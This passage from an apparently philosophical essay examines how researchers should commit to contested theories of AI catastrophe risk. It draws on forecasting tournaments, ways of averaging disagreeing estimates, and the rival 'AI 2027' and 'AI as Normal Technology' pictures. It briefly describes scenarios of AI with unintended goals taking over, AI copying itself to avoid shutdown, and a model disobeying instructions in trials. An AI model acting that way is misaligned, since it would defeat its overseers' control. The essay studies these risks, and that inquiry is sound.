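| 0.12% | 4.01 | 6.01 | 5.99 |

At 5%, someone choosing a theory for the first time should endorse q, while someone who already endorses p should stay with it. This holds even if the two have the same evidence, talents and credence, and differ only in what they did before.

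### What should end the commitment

The last row of the table is troubling because, by this rule, a researcher whose credence has fallen to the sceptics' own figure should still endorse the catastrophe picture. A bonus of 2 points keeps p ahead at any credence above zero. A bonus of 1 point would be more reasonable, since p would lose once her credence fell below about 9%. But the constraint requires only that the value become much higher, and sets no upper limit.

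There are good reasons for some inertia. Objections sometimes turn out to be mistaken, and a field would waste a lot of effort if people abandoned expensive projects at the first bad result. A researcher who changes topics also loses time, equipment and expertise. But these reasons concern what will happen if she stays or leaves, and the rule already accounts for them. Someone who has spent ten years on p would contribute less to q than a newcomer with the right training, so endorsing q has less value for her. Adding a bonus just because she once chose p looks like the sunk cost fallacy.

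Endorsement also ends when the researcher learns that the theory is false, because the theory is then no longer a live option. This condition is little help with AI risk, since nobody will know before 2100 that a catastrophe by 2100 isn't going to happen, and a researcher could retire before then.

Her commitment could also end because other people joined her. Suppose so many researchers move to p that endorsing it is worth only what endorsing q was, 6 if true and 1 if false. At a credence of 20%, endorsing p is then worth 2.0, or 4.0 with the bonus, which is less than q's 5.0 even if q is as crowded as before. With these numbers, new colleagues could end her commitment but no evidence short of proof that p is false could, which can't be right for someone whose aim is to find the truth.

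Dixon's *No Hope for Conciliationism* proposes a stricter rule. Someone who isn't justified in believing a theory, and has good reason to think she almost certainly never will be, must give it up, by which Dixon means disbelieve it. Requiring disbelief goes too far. There may never be enough evidence to say whether a certain king had a limp, but that is no reason to think he didn't. The rule would still be useful for deciding when to stop working on a theory, because the researcher would have to say what evidence might one day justify believing it.

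She could probably give an answer, because the picture implies predictions about the near future, such as how hard it will be to control the next few generations of AI systems. She could write these predictions down in advance and decide how many would have to fail before she changed her topic. Neither Fleisher nor Dixon suggests this, but it would let her ignore a single bad result without committing her to ignore all bad results.

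### Asserting what one does not believe

Endorsers work on their theories and also say that the theories are true. Fleisher gives the real example of Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford. Larson and his colleagues wrote that genetics and archaeology "reveal" that people domesticated dogs twice, in different places. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said that if he was being bold he would give it seven out of ten.

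Fleisher explains this by distinguishing two kinds of assertion in research. Some advocate a theory, and the speaker expects her audience to argue with them rather than believe them on her word. Others report evidence, which she does expect people to accept on her word. Suppose the researcher writes in a paper that companies won't learn to control advanced AI in time, and that a certain model disobeyed its instructions in 12 out of 100 trials. She needs only to endorse the claim about companies, but she needs to know the result of the trials because other people will build on it.

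Many philosophers think a sincere assertion has to express a belief. Fleisher replies that sincerity means not trying to deceive. Someone who shouts "Go home!" while secretly wanting the other person to stay is insincere, whatever she believes. At a philosophy conference, everyone knows speakers defend positions they may doubt, so nobody is misled.

Jackson calls it spineless for a philosopher to declare in a lecture that a theory is correct but say over drinks that he is only 40% confident of it. He seems to her to have abandoned his position. Fleisher thinks it can take courage to work for years on a theory that is probably wrong, at some risk to one's career. He adds that on some controversial questions a person may simply believe her view. For example, he thinks people can know that factory farming is wrong because they can see that the animals suffer, and that others disagree because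 of habit and the pleasure of eating meat.

Someone worried about AI catastrophe might want to say the same, and explain away the sceptics by pointing to the money in AI or the comfort of assuming that things will be fine. But sceptics can point to the attention that alarming predictions attract. People also can't see a future catastrophe the way they can see a suffering animal.

Larson's example also gives little support for asserting something at a credence of 10%. Its credence of 70% is too low for certainty, but many people would call it belief.

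A larger difficulty is that the audience may not know the conventions. Fleisher accepts that outsiders may take advocacy for testimony, but he thinks the benefits of debate outweigh the occasional confusion, and that researchers should help people understand how speaking in a journal differs from speaking to the public. This is probably enough for research on moths, but journalists and officials read papers about AI risk, and some authors write partly for them. A minister who reads that companies won't learn to control AI in time can't tell that the author thinks the odds of this are about even.

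Buckwalter (2023) argues in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, that authors should believe the central claims they publish. The article does not survey academics. Buckwalter is tempted to think that several fields accept such a norm, but says that nobody has investigated this systematically.

Buckwalter argues that the norm makes authors qualify what they say. Critics of the norm cite the physicist William Henry Bragg as evidence that science can benefit from claims whose authors don't believe them. In 1907 and 1908 Bragg published articles saying that X-rays might be made of matter, or even "almost surely" were, but his letters from the time suggest that he considered this only the best model available. Buckwalter replies that Bragg hedged at least some of his published statements, as the norm requires. He also argues that readers and referees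 have to trust authors on many things they can't check, and that academic publishing could hardly survive if hoaxes became normal.

Buckwalter's norm, which requires authors to believe their claims, would restrict AI risk researchers very little. A researcher could still rebut an objection to a theory she rejects, as long as she claims only that the objection fails. She could also write, and believe, that certain safeguards will fail if control methods arrive late. A debate limited to such claims might be a little duller, but a minister could read it without being misled about what the researchers believe. Fleisher has one good reply, that requiring authors to believe their claims gives them a motive to talk themselves into believing them. Conditional claims reduce that danger, since it is much easier to believe that one thing would follow from another than to believe both.

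### Can a conciliationist use this theory?

Conciliationism is itself disputed, so Lewis had to exempt it from his own modesty. Fleisher imagines Connie, a philosopher who defends conciliationism. When she meets able colleagues who reject it, she lowers her credence in it below 50%, as the theory requires, and can no longer believe it. Many philosophers have concluded that someone in her position must give the theory up. Fleisher replies that she can go on endorsing it, since endorsement doesn't need a high credence and her work still helps the field.

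Dixon objects that philosophers also disagree about endorsement. Jackson and Lara Buchak, who are presumably Fleisher's peers, think that the right attitude to a disputed theory is a belief that one can hold despite a low credence. Connie should therefore, by her own principle, suspend judgement about whether it is rational to endorse conciliationism. Dixon's target is the belief that endorsing the theory is rational, which Connie needs to defend herself, so it would not help to reply that conciliationism applies to beliefs and not to endorsements. She could try to endorse the claim that her endorsement is rational, instead of believing it, but someone who believes the earth is flat could do the same.

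The objection shows that a conciliationist can't be very confident of any philosophical theory about research commitment, but it gives her less reason to doubt the practice itself. Ellie has probably never heard of endorsement, and Fleisher designed his norms so that people could meet them without knowing the word. As Dixon himself says, Fleisher's opponents Buchak and Jackson accept that disputed views can be worth pursuing, and argue about which attitude a person should have while pursuing them. If all the peers agree that the researcher may continue, she has no disagreement with them on that question to conciliate about.

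Fleisher's defence leaves the researcher with a more practical problem. He says that nobody should base policy advice on a theory they merely endorse. But she merely endorses conciliationism, and it was her reason for lowering her credence from 20% to 10.06%. Fleisher himself says that a credence lowered for this reason should be used only in research on disagreement. She would then discuss 10.06% with philosophers and give the minister 20%, which reverses the separation policy.

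He responds that people can have good reason to compromise in a particular case whether or not they accept a general theory. Connie should still become less confident of her share of the restaurant bill when her friend gets a different answer. Similarly, a person who rejects utilitarianism can still buy someone apples instead of oranges because the apples will make them happier.

The compromise estimate has to rest on a judgement that these particular sceptics are the researcher's peers, which is harder to establish than it was with the bill. Fleisher thinks conciliationism is too disputed for anyone to apply it to every disagreement outside research. A minister who asks why the figure is 10% and not 20% therefore deserves an answer about the people involved rather than a general principle about peers.

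### Does advocacy change what advocates believe?

Separation requires the researcher's credence to keep matching the evidence while she spends her working life arguing for one side, and there is good reason to doubt that it will.

Palmira relies on the work of Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think that human reasoning evolved to produce and judge arguments. People argue better for views they hold than for views they are only considering, and they work harder to find flaws in the opposite view. But Mercier and Sperber count confirmation bias and motivated reasoning among the habits that make people good advocates, and these habits can also make people more confident when they encounter evidence against their views.

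More direct evidence comes from experiments that give people a side to argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign experienced debaters to one side of a motion at random, so earlier opinions can't explain later differences between the sides. Debaters came to think that the facts favoured their assigned side, and became more confident that it was the stronger one. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the arguments on both sides and under a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers.

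Lawyers are supposed to be able to argue for a client while keeping an independent view of the case, as the defence attorney in Dellsén's example does. Melnikoff and Strohminger tested this in ten experiments, reported in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (2020). Giving people a reason to advocate for someone changed their beliefs about that person's character and guilt, even when the experimenters paid them to be accurate. The effect also appeared in professional lawyers.

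These studies measured the effects of brief advocacy on someone else's behalf, whereas a researcher argues for years for a theory she chose. The effect might wear off as she gets used to the work, or it might build up as she forgets the opposing arguments and makes friends with people who agree with her. The second seems more likely, but experiments on debaters can't show it. The experiments are still evidence against the assumption that careful people can prevent the effect by trying.

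Fleisher doesn't answer this objection directly, though he hopes that recognising endorsement will help people tell commitments that serve inquiry from those that come from motivated reasoning. Having a word for the difference probably helps a little, because someone who can say "I endorse this but give it 10%" has less need to defend the number along with the theory. But the lawyers had already learned the distinction in their training, and it didn't protect them.

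Averaging with the sceptics doesn't remove the bias either. If years of advocacy raise the researcher's own figure from 20% to 30%, her average with one sceptic rises from 10.06% to 15.06%. The sceptics are advocates too, and their figure may have drifted down, but it is already 0.12%, so any further drift can lower the average by at most 0.06 points. Averaging percentages this way therefore lets the concerned camp's bias affect the result far more than the sceptics' bias does.

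The researcher could reduce the problem by writing down her estimate and her reasons before she starts arguing, and by citing new evidence for any later change. This wouldn't make the first estimate right, and people can always find new evidence that favours their side. She could also let somebody with no theory to defend make the estimate that goes to the minister. Palmira's experiments suggest that people who lean towards a theory are the best at arguing for it, and the experiments on debaters and lawyers suggest that arguing for a theory makes people lean towards it further. A field may therefore want its most committed advocates to supply the arguments, and other people to estimate how likely those arguments are to be right.

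## The split measured and a compromise computed, 2022 to 2026

The figures of 20% and 0.12% come from a project that followed a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. The others were superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier tournaments.

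### Four months of argument

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people whose predictions come true. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that this works poorly for existential risk, because the stakes are extreme, feedback is slow and it is hard to find near-term events that indicate long-run outcomes. Forecasters also could not be rewarded after correctly predicting human extinction. The tournament described in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* therefore had incentives both for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to share important information during its four stages of deliberation.

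According to the organisers' first report, published in 2023, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 12% and 2%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts over four months of discussion.

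They think this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would make the same forecasts, so bias isn't the only possible explanation. But those participants also overestimated how much long-run AI risk other people saw, which is harder to explain without bias. A researcher who thinks her peers agree with her more than they do will move too little when she tries to compromise.

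### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues studied a smaller group and a single topic. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. They found the experts through the wider effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because they chose people who disagreed strongly, the two medians show how far apart informed people can be but give little evidence of where most informed people stand.

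Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

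The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

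In an example of a fairly good crux, a concerned person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate would fall sharply, to 6.2%, if it happened, and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The two groups' most informative questions were also mostly different. The concerned group wanted to know about methods for controlling AI, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

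The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Because the question extended the period and included less severe disasters at the same time, the answers can't show which change narrowed the gap. But timing clearly matters. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, yet the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

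The groups started from different comparisons: the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons concern facts rather than values, which matters because a compromise probability makes sense only if the dispute is about what will happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reach a similar conclusion from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, using language models to identify each guest's premises. On existential risk, guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample of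 experts, but the finding fits what happened in the eight-week project.

### Are they peers?

On Kelly's definition, peers are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) gives some reason to doubt that AI experts meet this definition. Field surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning, most of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and, if necessary, switch off. Others expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent with drives of its own. Those who were least worried also knew least about the ideas behind the worry. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such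 as resources and self-preservation.

The sceptics' unfamiliarity with safety research may be a result of their scepticism rather than its cause, since people who find a subject implausible rarely learn its vocabulary. Safety researchers were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and about ten of those who did were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. The superforecasters in the 2023 project spent more than twice as many hours reading as their opponents, and their final estimate of the risk was still 0.12%.

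In the looser sense, peers are people who are equally likely to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* offers a test of this, using the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

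Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more:

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

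Both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't expect too little from technology in general. Among the participants, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so the results didn't show which camp to trust about 2100.

So the researcher has no good evidence that she is either more or less reliable than the sceptics. That is a reason to treat them roughly as peers, as it would be for any two people of unknown competence. However, the tournament's AI experts are an imperfect stand-in for her camp, because the concerned group of 2023 was selected partly for being worried.

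### A panel overtaken by mathematics

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a few hundred experts, about 60 superforecasters and a larger sample of the public for new forecasts about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

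Experts on the panel estimated what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched the "rapid" scenario for AI progress. The first version of the panel's report misreported the average answer, 23%, as the average expert's chance of rapid progress by 2030. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened and 15% would claim to see it if it didn't. Her answer should be (0.1 × 90%) + (0.9 × 15%), or 22.5%. The Institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error.

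The correction doesn't affect the panel's forecast about mathematics, because the experts gave that probability directly. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions in August and September 2025, including one about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less for 2040.

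On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof came from one of the company's internal systems, along with a version that a computer can check. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) credits mathematicians and AI models working together, and notes that the proof follows a strategy close to one that three mathematicians had suggested.

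Events with a 10% chance do happen. Some panellists also thought the early dates nearly impossible regardless of AI's mathematical ability, because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But the error fits a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had done better, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, a member of the panel, had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters had, however, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Sceptics can fairly point to that, because their case depends more on how quickly AI changes the world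 than on what it can do in a test.

Forecasters change their minds when events contradict their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, with the second round in April and May 2026. They used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which the maximum, 10, means something as momentous as the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. Discussion had produced no comparable change in 2022 or 2023.

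The next wave asked about catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Without either assumption, the median was 5%. (A wave in June and July turned to the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rapid progress to add ten years to American life expectancy in 2100, compared with slow progress.)

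*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports four leading AI models' estimates of the chance of a similar catastrophe. Their median for 2100 was 12.3%. Two months earlier, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the Institute's own test. But the four models learned from text written by people, including those in both camps, so their estimates are not independent of the camps' views. The estimates also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

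### Two ways to meet in the middle

Averaging 20% and 0.12% in the ordinary way, with the arithmetic mean, gives 10.06%, or about 10.1%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% becomes 0.0012 / 0.9988, or about 0.0012. The rule multiplies the two odds and takes the square root:

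√(0.25 × 0.0012014) ≈ 0.0173

Dividing 0.0173 by 1.0173 turns it back into a probability of 1.7%.

If odds are the right measure, both sides concede equally under the geometric rule. The researcher divides her odds by about 14 and the sceptic multiplies hers by the same factor. Under the arithmetic rule, the researcher divides her odds by 2.2 and the sceptic multiplies hers by 93.

The arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability if the researcher thinks that one camp is right but can't tell which. She gives each camp a 50% chance of being right, so the total is (0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 0.12%) = 10.06%. The arithmetic mean also gives the same total when the risk is divided into parts. Suppose the researcher divides her 20% into 19% for an AI takeover and 1% for human misuse of AI, while the sceptic divides her 0.12% into 0.01% and 0.11%. Averaging each part and adding the results still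 gives 10.06%. The geometric rule gives about 0.5% for takeover and 0.3% for misuse, a total of 0.8%, which is less than half of the 1.7% it gives for the undivided risk.

One argument for the geometric rule is that people who learn something new get the same answer whether they update before or after combining their estimates. Suppose both sides accept a finding that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. That multiplies everyone's odds by four, so the researcher goes to 50% and the sceptic to 0.48%. The geometric rule then gives 6.5%, the same as applying the finding to their earlier combined estimate of 1.7%. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. The mean of the new estimates is 25.2%, but applying the finding to the old mean of 10.06% gives 30.9%.

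A defender of the arithmetic mean can reasonably reply that the finding was more likely if the researcher's picture was right than if the sceptic's was, so it should also raise the weight on her picture, from 50% to about 61%. With the new weights, the average of the new estimates is also 30.9%.

The rules also fail in opposite ways. If the sceptic lowers her estimate a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 10%, because it depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. The geometric mean falls tenfold, to 0.17%, and would fall to zero if she said exactly zero, so a single very confident sceptic can overrule almost everybody.

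The accuracy check doesn't show which camp is right. In that check, the median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. But with 11 people on each side and no overlap, the median falls in the gap between the camps, and its position depends only on the forecasts of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other group.

Geometric averaging seems best suited to people who share a rough picture of the future but differ over how strongly the evidence supports it. Here one camp pictures slow change and the other the arrival of a more intelligent species, so the arithmetic mean fits them better. The choice of mean changes the answer by a factor of six, and any policy based on the figure depends on that choice too, so anyone who reports a compromise should say how they computed it.

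### Weights from a track record

Equal weights are only a starting point. If one camp has predicted better, it should count for more. The effect depends on the rule:

| Weight on concerned camp : sceptical camp | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| 1 : 1 | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 5.1% | 0.45% |

Over all 38 questions, the tournament's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, which suggests equal weights. But on the four AI questions, the experts gave each actual result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. These four results are far from independent, because one general improvement in language models would raise every score. Counting them as one result with an average ratio favours the experts by a little under 3 to 1, which roughly matches the top row. Multiplying the ratios as if the results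 were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, and the arithmetic mean with those weights would be close to 20%.

Even that may be too generous to the researcher. Both camps already expected very capable AI by 2100, so faster progress has little bearing on much of their disagreement, such as whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals and how well society will respond. It mainly affects timing, but timing is a large part of the dispute, since one camp's date is 2045 and the other's is 2450.

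The sceptics could also claim some support for their expectation of slow change. A simple rule that nothing would change did at least as well as individual forecasters over the 38 questions, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. This is weak evidence about the chance of a first catastrophe, because a rule that always predicts no catastrophe is right until one happens. Giving the concerned camp some extra weight seems reasonable after the surprises of 2025 and 2026, but any ratio as precise as 3 to 1 would be guesswork.

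### What the numbers already contain

All these calculations treat 20% and 0.12% as independent impressions, but the participants may have reported all-things-considered estimates. The 2023 project's question, "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?", doesn't specify which kind of answer to give. People who want to be accurate have a reason to use everything they know, including what others think.

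Participants do seem to have taken some of their peers' opinions into account. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its peers would change their minds about AI risk. They suspect people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. If so, the 20% is partly a camp's shared opinion, and eleven people who hold it provide less evidence than eleven independent judgements would.

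The sceptics' published figure of 0.12% could come from someone who ignores the other camp or from someone who defers to it quite a lot. If the sceptics averaged percentages, they can't have given the other camp much weight, because even a sceptic whose own impression was exactly zero would reach 0.12% by giving a 20% estimate a weight of just 0.6%. But if they averaged odds geometrically, a sceptic with an independent impression of 0.01% would report 0.12% after giving the concerned camp nearly a third of the weight.

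If both camps had already moved towards each other by the same proportion, the compromise would be the same, because the two shifts would cancel out. It would change if only one side had moved, as with the two rain forecasters. If the concerned participants privately thought the probability was 40% and had already averaged that with the sceptics' 0.12%, averaging again would give about 10% instead of 20%.

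The published medians can't distinguish these cases, so 10.1% is a compromise between the numbers the camps reported, which may differ from what each would have thought alone. Later surveys could easily fix this by asking each person both what they believe now and what they would believe if nobody disagreed with them. Until then, the researcher can at least ask the sceptics she meets the second question herself.

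## Research agendas built on one camp's picture, 2023 to 2026

In April 2025, about two weeks apart, two teams published opposing pictures of the future of AI, and both have since built research programmes on their own pictures. Each team started from its working convictions rather than by averaging its estimates with the other's, and those convictions have led the teams to very different questions.

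### Two pictures and the questions they suggest

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a detailed story about the next few years, written by a team under Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its main premise is that AI will speed up AI research. By early 2026 in the story, a fictional company makes progress on algorithms 50% faster with AI's help than it would without it. The better AI that results speeds up research further. About a year after AI takes over coding, it is far better than the best humans at every kind of mental work, and it has goals that its makers never intended. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people keep control, with a good deal of luck.

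The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a company trains it, so faster research need not bring faster change. Electricity hardly affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control, since organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has done well on less important ones.

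| | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What drives change | AI that improves AI | People and organisations learning to use AI |
| How long it takes | Years | Decades |
| Main protection | Giving AI safe goals, and slowing down to make time for this | Controls on how people use AI, and stronger defences around likely targets |
| Questions they want studied | How fast AI is learning to choose good experiments; whether a country could hide a secret AI project | How criminals actually use AI; why it takes so long for inventions to come into use |

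Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists many more questions in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026. One is how far a cut in computing power would slow an intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself. His team's best guess is that cutting computing power to a tenth would make it six times slower. The answer is of little use if no intelligence explosion ever happens. Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the gap between what AI can do and how reliably it does it, work that their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, dates to February 2026. That work would matter much less if AI were about to solve its own reliability problems.

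Some questions suit neither picture and get little attention. Larsen writes that mainstream economists expect growth to continue at about 3% a year, while he expects superhuman AI to make it explosive. He thinks this divide is a large part of why so few economists have studied what such AI would do to the economy. Slow versions of the catastrophe picture are another example. In episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Larsen's co-author Eli Lifland gives a one-in-five chance that AI will take more than about ten years to get from automating coding to superintelligence. He finds these cases harder to analyse, and less pressing because people could deal with them later. That is a sensible reason for one team to set them aside, but Kitcher's and Strevens's models divide researchers between two theories, and a field divided only in this way could leave nobody studying the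 cases in between.

### Working from a story one doubts

*AI 2027* includes some details that Lifland and his coauthors didn't think were likely. Lifland says they made themselves choose a specific goal for the AIs, although he recalls giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but it would have given readers less to check or dispute.

A story made up only of likely events can also be misleading. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who always picked the most likely outcome for the month would include no extraordinary events, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. So the authors had a practical reason to include events they didn't expect, much as Bratman's builder has a practical reason to assume the highest bills.

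The team keeps its forecasts separate from its model's output. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. With Brendan Halstead's assumptions, the model gave a 70% chance of this happening by January 2030. He thought that was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo had evidence that AI's boost to programmers' speed was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used a figure of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. This is close to what the forum writers recommended. But Lifland and Greenblatt both helped write the team's next scenario, and deferring to them doesn't narrow the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

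The forecasts have moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could match top experts at almost everything was 2028, and he later moved it to 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought his date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, the team judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. These revisions didn't change the questions the team was asking, but they were only a year or two each way, so they don't show how the team would react to evidence against the picture itself.

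### Why each side finds the other hard to follow

Narayanan and Kapoor think that commitment to one worldview makes the other hard to understand. Their September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology* describes a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, evidence and methods that support one another. When the *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and counts the lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness. But Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are only worth writing for someone who already shares the *AI 2027* team's view of how technology changes society.

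The two sides also disagree about what their main disagreement is. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the central issue is whether AI will start improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed this in their essay, because they think even a self-improving AI would have to wait for people, institutions and experiments in the outside world.

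The two camps even read present-day evidence differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and takes this as a sign that AI is spreading extremely fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. A better survey could settle how many doctors use AI for each task, but it would be harder to agree on which uses count as the spread of a transformative technology.

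There is evidence that the barrier is not so high. In the 2023 forecasting project, each camp could summarise the other's arguments well and still disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that moderated conversations have gone better than written replies, and they mention in their guide that they were working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of what they agree on.

Their warning against middle positions also seems too strong. They say that anyone who mixes parts of the two pictures risks being inconsistent. But they grant in the same guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that a person may accept one set without the other. Someone could consistently expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and doubt that people will be able to control it.

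Narayanan and Kapoor have said what might prove them wrong. They accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be mistaken if AI comes to improve itself. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. An AI model has since matched superforecasters on one test, which does not refute the prediction, but a small further improvement might. Fleisher's account of endorsement lacked conditions like these, which a committed researcher can use to decide when to reconsider.

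### Assumptions announced in advance

Google DeepMind based the research plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025, lead author Rohin Shah) on premises that it openly calls assumptions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most mental work.) The paper assumes that developers will keep using roughly today's methods, that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level, and that nobody knows how soon it will get there. It also assumes that abilities will grow fairly smoothly as companies add computing power and effort, and it allows that AI may speed up AI research.

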